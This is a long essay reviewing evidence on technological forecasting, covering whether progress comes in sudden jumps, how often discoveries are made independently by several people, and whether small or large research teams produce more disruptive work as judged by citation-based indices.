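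The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. This may be because hardly anybody was trying to maximise these features. Engineers could have built a gun like the Paris Gun earlier, but a weapon so inaccurate that it could barely hit a city had little military use until the Germans wanted to frighten Parisians.

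For a less biased sample, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read up on each and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the jump as big in 12 cases, including aviation, radar, printing and aluminium, which became cheap after chemists found a better way to extract it. He thought the telephone probably had no jump.

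Twelve out of 50 is 24%. Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which puts the bottom of his range at 8%. The wide range partly reflects differences of judgement. For example, he counts Gutenberg's printing press as a big jump, while AI Impacts found the fall in the price of books too unclear to classify. Sempere worked mostly from Wikipedia entries and did not calculate the size of any jump in years of progress. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

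He also estimated how long big jumps take to arrive. Leaving out printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever came later. That implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have a big jump at some point. If one technology in ten does, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year. Someone who extends a trend by 20 years would then face about a 2% chance of a big jump, or 18% if the technology were one that has such a jump at some point.

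These numbers come from eleven waits, so they are little more than a starting point, but they make smooth progress a reasonable default over a couple of decades. That default is still risky for any particular technology, because a forecaster rarely knows in advance whether it will progress smoothly or in jumps.

### Smooth for whom?

In the comments on Sempere's survey, one reader argued that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress is almost useless, because with enough archives, hindsight and variables, people can make any development look continuous. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years without realising what it would lead to. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers. European shipbuilders, for instance, improved their ships gradually, but the effects were still sudden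 for the Aztecs.

Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, and he still counts it as a jump because it improved so fast. German submarines became much less effective as a result.

The reader's complaint is fair when people choose the measure afterwards, since almost any invention looks smooth on some scale and abrupt on another. It is weaker against a forecaster who chooses a measure beforehand and publishes a date. If specialists had used the range of aeroplanes to predict that someone would fly across the Atlantic in about 1919, the prediction would have been valuable even though nobody else was paying attention. It would not necessarily have prepared other people for the consequences.

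The same readers disagreed about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest earlier model. One reader saw continuous progress, because next-word prediction had improved about as much as earlier results suggested. Another replied that GPT-3 might still have jumped in reasoning or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. Both thought it probably hadn't made such a jump, but they disagreed about how to find out.

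This is a problem for the argument about transformative technology, because such technology is defined by how it changes society, and nobody has a long series of measurements of that. A forecaster has to use a substitute, such as chip density or the length of task an AI system can complete, and assume that society will change when the substitute reaches a certain level. That assumption can be wrong even if the substitute follows its trend perfectly.

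### Every machine has ancestors

The historian George Basalla defends continuity in a different sense in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from earlier ones. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, developed from a much older Indian device, though Americans often treat it as having no precedent. Early electric motors copied the layout of steam engines, with magnets in place of pistons. Basalla thinks people see breaks in this history because they forget the earlier devices behind an invention, make heroes of inventors and mistake a large change in society for a large change in the machine.

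The cotton gin fits his view quite well, even by AI Impacts' measures. Whitney's machine was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but American cotton production grew about as fast before it as after, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

But technologies that build on earlier ones don't always improve smoothly. The first atomic bombs drew on decades of nuclear physics and on existing aircraft, guns and conventional explosives, yet their performance was thousands of years ahead of the trend. Basalla's evidence is therefore much stronger support for the claim that technology is cumulative than for the claim that it is continuous.

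### After the jump

How a jump affects the dates of later milestones depends on the rate of progress afterwards. If progress continues at its old rate, a 24-year jump brings every later milestone forward by 24 years, but the rate often changes. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

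Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are an example. The highest temperature at which any known material did this rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after the jump. At the new rate, the next 57 degrees would take ten years instead of 139. This change of speed mattered about as much to a forecaster as the 140-year jump itself.

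Egypt's pyramids illustrate the opposite. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, builders reached a height of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. An Egyptian who treated the pyramids as the start of a trend would have expected towers of several hundred metres within a few generations.

Fisher and Severini think no amount of data will settle what the long-run trend is. They imagine a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which hold up further innovation. Progress accelerates if innovations outpace bottlenecks, stagnates if bottlenecks outpace innovations, and continues at a steady pace if neither does. They argue that the outcome a person expects depends largely on beliefs about history that no experiment can test.

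One of their arguments for caution is mistaken, because falling research productivity needn't slow progress if effort grows fast enough to make up for it, as it did with chips. They cite the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and contrast this with the doubling that believers in rapid progress would expect.

They are more convincing when they object to long forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and distrusted anything longer. A ten-year projection of chip density depends on a few known processes continuing, and anyone can check it after ten years. Kurzweil's curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s assumes that the origin of life and the improvement of computers belong to a single process, and a decade of good chip data can't establish that.

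## Would someone else have made the discovery, and how much later?

The effect of companies taking over research from individuals depends partly on how much the individuals mattered. If an engineer invents a better battery in 2030, and a rival working independently would have invented it in 2031, she brought it forward by one year, however brilliant she was, compared with thirty years if nobody else would have thought of it until 2060.

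### The electric railway had six inventors

The usual evidence that discoveries don't depend on particular people is multiple discovery, in which people or groups independently make the same finding or invention at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010), and found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

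In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, so only discoveries made once need a special explanation. He noted that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and that other people made them again. Most discoveries are never tested this way, because rivals stop looking once somebody publishes. Merton thought scientists' anxiety about being first was a sign that the rivals existed. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

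Some independent discoveries come very close together. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed patents for integrated circuits in 1959. Alonzo Church published a proof in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic, and Alan Turing published his own in 1937.

But Church and Turing produced different things. Church worked with a notation for functions, while Turing imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. That machine later became the standard way to describe what a computer can do. Without Turing, mathematicians would have had the theorem just as soon, but they might have waited longer for the machine. Other pairs differ even more. Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884 were different types of engine.

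Some pairs weren't independent either. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. This example comes from Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Potter tried to count multiples in a list that wasn't compiled to illustrate them, using about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases he found more than one serious effort, or at least an earlier description that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

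That is a lot of duplication, but well short of the claim in Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at about the same time. Lemley, a law professor, also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This evidence supports the claim less than it seems to, because people mostly sue over patents that are worth money, and a defendant can infringe a broad patent without having invented the same device.

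### The discoveries nobody made

Even a perfect list of multiples would leave out the findings that nobody made. Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who thinks scientific genius is extinct, used a chance model to show why this matters. In the model, discoverers land on possible findings at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If each finding gets $\mu$ independent discoverers on average in some period, the share that gets exactly $k$ is

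$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

With an average of one discoverer each, 37% of findings get none, 37% get one and 26% get two or more.

| Average discoverers per finding | Nobody | One | Two or more | Multiples among findings made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

In the third row, scientists missed more than a third of the discoveries they could have made in the period, even though 42% of the known discoveries were multiples. A historian who saw that 42% might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable. Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers and a miss rate of about 41%. Somebody may still make the missed discoveries later.

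These miss rates depend on the model. Other chance models can produce the same numbers of doubles and triples but imply very different numbers of findings that nobody makes. The model also assumes that every finding has the same average number of discoverers, which seems to be wrong. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the model with several collections, including Merton's 264 multiples and the 1,434 that Simonton gathered over a decade. All of them had more findings with many discoverers than the model predicts. One would expect this if some problems attract many researchers and others hardly any.

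For a larger sample, Li and his co-authors selected 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations and scored high on the disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper without citing the work that paper built on. They counted two of these papers as versions of one breakthrough if both had displaced the same earlier paper. This test is loose enough to pair James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's from the same year, because both displaced a mistaken model with three strands. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence, so their discovery was hardly independent. The index can also miss real multiples. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index counts later work that cites both as evidence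 that the first merely extended the second.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data can't establish this, because the dataset contains only breakthroughs that somebody made.

### Getting scooped

Independent discoveries of the same thing are much rarer in ordinary research than on lists of famous inventions. The economist Matt Clancy collects several estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the chance of being scooped on any one project was around 2.5%.

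Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, among scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists normally submit a finished structure to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see the losing team's work as well as the winner's. They counted teams working on closely related proteins as making the same discovery, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

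Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. Many of them had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The pairs are useful for studying how twins differ, but they are a poor guide to how common twins are, because his method could detect only papers that had enough citations and enough citing articles available in full. Patents give the lowest figure. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which Clancy compares with about 6.3 million successful applications, or roughly one dispute for every 5,000.

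The most likely reason for the gap between these rates and Potter's 38% is that important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

Clancy uses the scooping rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to make a missed discovery. If the chance that someone else makes it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for an important problem, that chance falls to 12%. The average wait is one divided by the yearly rate, so it would be about 40 years for a typical finding and 10 for an important one.

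Assuming a constant yearly chance of discovery is a big simplification. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on something like the transistor in 1926, when the available materials were almost certainly too poor to build a working one. Bell Labs came across his patent only in 1948, when it filed for its own transistor. The yearly chance of someone building a working transistor was close to zero for much of that time and then rose quickly, so an average over the whole period would have been too high at first and too low later.

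The Cold War provides a rough check, because it kept many Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more often. But it isn't clear that the new contact greatly improved the quality of mathematics overall, perhaps because each side had already found, or heard about, the other's most important results.

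Discoveries that look important only in hindsight are the most likely to stay missed, since few people are trying to make them. Gene editing with CRISPR, which Amodei thinks came decades late, may be an example. Potter suspects this risk is small, because his list includes findings that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and independent discovery by more than one person is common throughout the list. He calls this weak evidence. His list also has the same gap as the others, because an invention that everyone overlooked couldn't have got onto Wikipedia's timeline.

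### Losing one team out of four

The delay from losing a discoverer depends on how many others are working on the problem. Imagine four independent teams, each with a 5% yearly rate of success. Together they have a rate of 20%, so they need 1/0.20 = 5 years on average. Three teams need 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years. Losing one team therefore costs 1.7 years. For $n$ teams that each have a rate $\lambda$, the cost is

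$$\frac{1}{(n-1)\lambda} - \frac{1}{n\lambda} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)\lambda}$$

At the same 5% rate, losing one of two teams costs ten years, while losing one of ten costs less than three months.

The 1.7-year figure is an average that includes the cases in which the missing team would have lost the race anyway. Each of the four teams comes first one time in four. When it does, the other three would have needed another 6.7 years on average, and a quarter of 6.7 is 1.7. The longer delay is the relevant figure for a historian who wants to know what the actual winner contributed, and the 1.7-year average is relevant for a company deciding whether to keep a fourth team.

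In this model, the losing teams are no closer to success on the day the winner finishes than when they began. That is reasonable if the discovery depends on a lucky guess, but not if the work consists of a series of known steps, because the runner-up may then be almost done. Elisha Gray reached the patent office only a few hours after Alexander Graham Bell, so without Bell the telephone would probably have been delayed very little.

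The model also gives a fairly precise meaning to Merton's view of genius. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) thought that other scientists would eventually rediscover whatever a genius finds, but that it would take a considerable number of them. In the model, a physicist with a 20% yearly rate of success is worth four colleagues with 5% each. If that is right, a company without an Einstein can make up for it by hiring enough other people. Merton's evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius took part in many multiple discoveries. This shows that others could match them on those discoveries, but it doesn't show that others could match them on the rest.

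Merton was also more cautious about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He pointed out that people looking back at multiples usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many scientists it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. He warned that if governments tried to avoid "wasteful duplication" by giving only one grant for each problem, a discovery could become far from inevitable. The formula supports his warning, since losing a team does the most harm when there are few teams.

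The winner can also delay others. The Wright brothers were the first to fly, but according to Lemley other builders soon had better aeroplanes, which the Wrights held up for more than a decade with patent lawsuits. He thinks patents may also speed up invention, because inventors hurry when they fear a rival will get the patent first, though he admits that the historical support for this is far from uniform.

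### Four teams with one idea

The calculation assumes that the teams' chances are independent. If they copy each other so closely that they all succeed or fail together, four teams take as long as one would, an average of 20 years instead of 5. Losing one team then causes no delay, unless the others were copying that team.

Partial copying is more realistic. Say there are two approaches to a problem, only one can work, and nobody knows which. If all four teams pick the same approach, half the time they succeed after an average of five years, and half the time they get nowhere until they switch. If two teams try each approach, the discovery takes ten years on average, but it doesn't depend on every team guessing correctly. In that case, losing one team at random delays the discovery by five years on average, because half the time it leaves only one team on the approach that works.

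Once a team has found a method that works, other teams will progress faster by copying it than by sticking with their own. But rivals sometimes contribute more to a field when they can't copy. Lemley describes how James Watt's broad patents drove other engineers to look for different kinds of steam engine, one of which made steam power practical.

Four companies with similar staff, the same published papers and the same idea of what will work may therefore together have much less than four times one company's chance of success, which a count of their researchers wouldn't show.

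### When a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Since the deaths were unrelated to how the collaborators' own work was going, losing the scientists probably caused the fall.

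But in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the star's field while other scientists published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive.

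This is good evidence that a field in the life sciences can do without its leader, and even that some leaders hold others back. It is less informative about particular discoveries. The newcomers went in new directions, so nobody knows whether they found what the star would have found, or how long that would have taken. The stars were also already well known when they died, and their earlier discoveries stayed in use.

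### What an earlier discovery is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability in its most general form, the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't stop. An earlier version of the entry covered only "important basic capabilities". That narrower claim is easier to accept, because quite different devices can often provide the same capability.

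The conjecture doesn't help predict when a discovery will be made. It would be true whether people developed fusion power in 2050 or in the year 5000. It also depends on research continuing, and the Tasmanians' loss of bone tools is a reason not to take that for granted.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner than we otherwise would have. If a new vaccine saves 100,000 lives a year and a rival would have developed it three years later, its inventor deserves credit for about 300,000 lives. A mathematician who solves a famous problem a month before someone else may have shown extraordinary skill but changed very little. Bostrom allows that even a short gain can be very valuable if people use the result at once or others build on it.

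But a discovery doesn't help anyone until other people notice it. Cavendish made some of his discoveries well before anyone else, but chemistry gained nothing from them while they remained in his unpublished papers. Merton thought multiples aren't wasteful partly because a finding that two people announce is more likely to get attention. The date that matters to a forecaster is when people start using a finding, and a second discoverer can bring that date forward.

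The years saved on individual inventions also don't always add up when a larger technology needs several of them. An electric airliner might need both a better battery and a lighter motor. If engineers expect the battery in 2040 and the motor in 2035, an inventor who delivers the motor in 2030 won't bring the airliner forward. Delivering the battery in 2037 would bring it forward by three years.

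## Did individuals and small groups make the important discoveries?

The argument for early dates assumes that individuals and small groups made most of the important discoveries until companies took over. US patent records show that this change came later than one might expect. Individuals received more patents than companies until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s, according to Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*.

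*American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* recounts a 1927 *New York Times* editorial suggesting that teams of scientists at General Electric, AT&T and DuPont had replaced the "garret inventor". Yet Chester Carlson later invented the Xerox photocopier, and Samuel Ruben developed the batteries now sold as Duracell. Ruben licensed his patents to manufacturers and worked for them as a consultant. His main licensee, the P.R. Mallory Company, also had its own laboratories, so it is hard to say whether its products came from an individual or a company.

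### Who owned the patents?

Counts like Hintz's generally sort patents by owner, who isn't always the inventor. Under nineteenth-century American law only a person could receive a patent, as Lamoreaux and Sokoloff explain in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* (2005), but inventors could sign over their rights before the patent was issued. They did so for 18% of patents in 1870–71 and 29% in 1890–91. Some of these inventors worked for the company that got the patent, while others were independent and had found a buyer early. A patent in an individual's name might also belong to a company a month later.

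Lamoreaux and Sokoloff followed individual inventors. From samples of patents issued between 1870 and 1911, they picked everyone whose surname began with B and collected their patents for the 25 years before and after. Of the 545 who lived in the United States for at least part of their careers, 168 received ten or more patents, and together they held 81% of the group's total. Fifty-one of them signed patents over to at least four different buyers, as one would expect of people who sold inventions for a living. City directories also showed that the most productive inventors were rarely employees of the companies that acquired their patents.

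One such inventor, Elmer Sperry, helped start an electric lighting company in 1883, and running it worried him constantly. During his five years there, he applied for patents at half his usual rate. Afterwards he sold many of his inventions, founded companies to exploit others, and became a consultant to those companies as soon as he could.

The record supports the premise that individuals and small groups made the important discoveries fairly well up to about 1900, though these individuals depended on companies to buy and manufacture their inventions. In the early twentieth century, productive inventors increasingly formed long-term ties with one firm. In the north-east they mostly took jobs at large companies, while in the Midwest they were more likely to run firms named after themselves.

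### Zips, penicillin and insulin

In *The Sources of Invention*, Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) wrote case histories of inventions they considered important, rather than counting patents, which would give minor and major inventions equal weight. Of 61 major twentieth-century inventions, more than half came from individuals who chose their own direction and had very limited resources, according to the economist Murray Rothbard's summary in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. The list includes the zip, the ballpoint pen, the helicopter, air conditioning, insulin and penicillin.

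Rothbard was arguing against government-run research, so he had a reason to emphasise individuals. The count also depends on who qualifies as an individual. Penicillin came from a university laboratory, a university scientist invented the cyclotron (an early particle accelerator), and a general practitioner discovered insulin in a borrowed university laboratory. More than half of 61 means at least 31. If the true count was close to that minimum, moving these three cases to a category for universities would leave individuals with less than half.

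Jewkes and his co-authors left out atomic energy, the most famous product of large-scale research. Adding it would barely change the proportions, but a simple count gives the zip as much weight as the nuclear reactor.

Their count also reflects who had the idea more than who made it usable. Chemical companies tested large numbers of moulds to find a better strain for making penicillin, a task that suits a big organisation. Patients needed both the discovery and the better strain, so a company could get the drug to them sooner without having invented it.

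### A thousand patents in one name

Thomas Edison took out more than a thousand patents, in fields from the telegraph to concrete construction. According to Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, he did this with a community of craftsmen, mechanics and people trained in science. Counting the names on his patents would therefore credit a lone inventor with the work of what was in effect a small research company.

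Stories of individual inventors also tend to leave out their backers and rivals. When Sperry was a student with an idea for a better generator, the Cortland Wagon Company gave him a workshop, money to live on and a patent lawyer. Jewkes and his co-authors credit the jet engine to individuals, although rival inventors in Britain and Germany developed it at practically the same time.

Prizes make this worse because at most three people can share a Nobel Prize in science, however many did the work. A list of laureates will therefore always look like a list of individuals and very small groups.

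Perhaps small groups are a better unit for studying discovery than individuals. The *‘small groups’ directory*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, claims that much of the history of progress is the story of close-knit, competitive groups with surprisingly large effects. Its examples include the mathematicians who met in a café in Lwów and a society of Moravian sheep breeders. It is a list of successes, though, and many similar groups presumably discovered nothing. Testing the claim requires data on ordinary work as well as famous work.

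### More to learn before starting

Solitary work has become less common. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported that teams were replacing solo authors in nearly all fields of science, and that inventors were increasingly patenting in teams. Wu, Wang and Evans report in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) that 78% of 42 million papers published between 1954 and 2014 had more than one author. Of the US patents issued between 1976 and 2014, 60% had more than one inventor.

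Jones's explanation is the burden of knowledge. Suppose a subject takes 16 years to master and students are willing to study for eight. Two people who learn different halves can cover it together. If the subject grows until it takes 40 years to master, students can either study for longer or each learn a fifth of it and work in teams of five.

If this is right, inventors should start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. In a 2009 paper on American inventors, Jones found that their age at first patent had risen, they switched fields less often and their teams had grown.

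Starting work later and working in larger teams both reduce what a given number of researchers can do. People who start work at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65 lose an eighth of their working lives. A project that needs five specialists instead of two leaves fewer people for other projects. A company that hires more researchers may therefore discover no more than it did before.

The education of inventors fits this explanation. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff examined "great inventors", people listed in the *Dictionary of American Biography* for their inventions. Among those born between 1820 and 1845, inventors with a college or graduate education in science, engineering or medicine received only 10% of patents, compared with around 60% among those born between 1865 and 1885. In Britain, B. Zorina Khan found few scientists, engineers or technicians among the great inventors until very late in the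 nineteenth century.

A degree may also have helped inventors impress investors, so these figures don't prove inventors needed the knowledge. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff think effective invention came to require more capital and more training, and that inventors had to build a reputation before anyone would back them. As a result, highly productive inventors became rarer relative to the population.

The industrial research laboratory may have been partly a response to the burden of knowledge. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) describes the laboratory as a way to combine specialised knowledge spread across many people.

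Recorded team sizes may also have grown more than actual ones. Edison's mechanics would be more likely to be named on a patent today, and a technician whom scientists once thanked in a footnote may now be a co-author. Cheaper communication has presumably made teams larger too, by letting people in distant cities write papers together.

### Thirty, ten and sixty

If teams now do most research, it matters whether they make the same kinds of discoveries that individuals did. Much of the evidence on this comes from the disruption index.

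To calculate the index for a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. $F$ is the number that cite the paper but nothing in its reference list. $B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one work in that list. $R$ is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself. The index is

$$D = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only the references, then $D = (30-10)/100 = 0.2$. The index runs from $-1$, when all the later papers cite both the new paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the new paper.

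Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Per Bak and others, introduced the theory of self-organised criticality, and most later researchers cited it without also citing its references. The other reported an experiment that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had already described. Later researchers almost always cited this paper together with earlier work, so it scored low on the index, although Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for the experiment. A low score therefore doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

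### Do small teams disrupt?

Wu and colleagues applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions and large teams to develop existing ones.

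Part of the difference arises because large and small teams do different kinds of science. A theorist can work alone, but experiments at a particle accelerator need hundreds of people. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter. About two-thirds of the difference remained. They also found that small teams drew on older and less popular work and waited longer for recognition.

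Large teams appear to do well at refining known designs, so they may help sustain trends that depend largely on refinement, such as rising chip density. A technology that needs a new idea might come later if fewer people work alone or in small groups.

Other researchers soon questioned the result. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli adjusted for the number of references and citations, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu reply that their critics counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention, so counting only early citations would underrate them.

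To test this, Lin and colleagues ran the critics' own statistical model on papers from different years. Larger teams looked more disruptive over short windows, but the relationship reversed at around ten years, and smaller teams looked more disruptive over windows of 20 and 25 years. The same reversal appeared when they measured one set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over five and twenty years, which rules out differences between papers as the cause. The result of their 2019 version of the original study, which covers 65 million works, also held up in 13 checks for other explanations, such as field, journal and self-citation.

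### The trouble with long reference lists

Huang and Xie (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, which analyses about 60 million publications. Larger teams cite more references, and a long reference list lowers the index whatever the paper contains.

The paper that scored 0.2 could have scored much lower if it had also cited a few well-known works. Suppose five of the 30 later papers that cited it but none of its original references also cited one of the added works. Those five would move from $F$ to $B$. If another 100 papers cited the added works but not the paper, they would join $R$. The score would then be $(25-15)/(25+15+160) = 0.05$, so the paper would look only a quarter as disruptive, even though the discovery and the number of papers citing it were the same.

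In the real data, the average score falls steeply as reference lists grow, turns negative at about 11 references and levels off near zero beyond about 30. Huang and Xie therefore randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher for every citation window from two to thirty years, and also with no time limit.

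This is a serious problem for the original finding, but random deletion may favour large teams. A solo author with ten references has probably chosen the ten most relevant works. Ten references picked at random from a team's list of forty will include some less relevant ones, which later papers are less likely to cite alongside the team's paper. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and treat the exercise as a diagnosis, not as proof of cause and effect.

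They also propose a new score, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. Suppose 40 later papers cite a paper, eight of them also cite its first reference, and 40 others cite that reference but not the paper. The score against the first reference is $(32-8)/(32+8+40) = 0.3$. If the score against its only other reference is 0.4, the paper gets 0.35. Adding a third reference no longer automatically lowers the score, because each comparison involves only one earlier work.

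On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The rise appears in the health, life, physical and social sciences, and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie tested the new one-reference score on six collections of work that experts had recognised as important. A randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper beats a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new score, compared with 73% on the standard index. For papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year, the figures are 95% and 26%, so these breakthroughs usually look less disruptive than ordinary papers on the standard index.

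That is strong evidence against using the standard index to detect breakthroughs, but it doesn't show that the new score measures disruption. Famous papers get many citations, and citations raise the score. Suppose 20 papers cite a discovery, five of them also cite a certain reference, and 100 others cite only the reference. The discovery scores $(15-5)/120$, or about 0.08. If ten times as many papers cited the discovery, with the same share also citing the reference, it would score $(150-50)/300$, or about 0.33. Larger teams also tend to receive more citations, so their higher scores could partly reflect popularity. Huang and Xie show that the number of references alone can't identify the prizewinners, but that doesn't rule out that the number of citations could.

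They also count authors directly, without using the index. Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same field and decade. This is hard to reconcile with the view that major discoveries come mainly from lone scientists. But a few huge collaborations may account for much of the average. Their test included 468 Nobel papers, and in a set that size, one paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two. Prize committees may also prefer the expensive experiment that confirms an idea to the paper that first suggested it.

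The standard disruption index can badly misjudge simultaneous discoveries. On 11 November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, and their papers cited each other. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that these mutual citations dropped both papers from the top 4% of disruption scores to the bottom 1%, although the discovery set off what physicists call the November Revolution. A newer measure, based on the distance between the research a paper builds on and the research it inspires, puts both in the top 7%.

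For scientific papers, the advantage of small teams is now in doubt, but it is too early to say that large teams are better. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the length of reference lists and still found that small teams did better over long periods, while Huang and Xie found the opposite for every window length. Neither study shows what would happen if someone added a fifth person to a team of four. Huang and Xie have no results for patents, which matter more to a forecast about technology. Wu and colleagues' 30% decline for patents might have the same flaw, since they used the same formula, but someone would have to check.

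### Is research becoming less disruptive?

The same index is the basis for a widely reported claim that science and technology are losing their ability to break new ground. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers had become far less disruptive since 1945, and patents since 1980. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average score fell by around 90%.

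*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces the fall to database entries with no references. If a paper has no references, $B$ and $R$ must both be zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Even a small share of such entries can create a large trend. Suppose entries without references all score 1 and all other papers score zero. If entries without references fall from 10% of the database to 2%, the average score falls from 0.10 to 0.02, or by 80%, although research hasn't changed.

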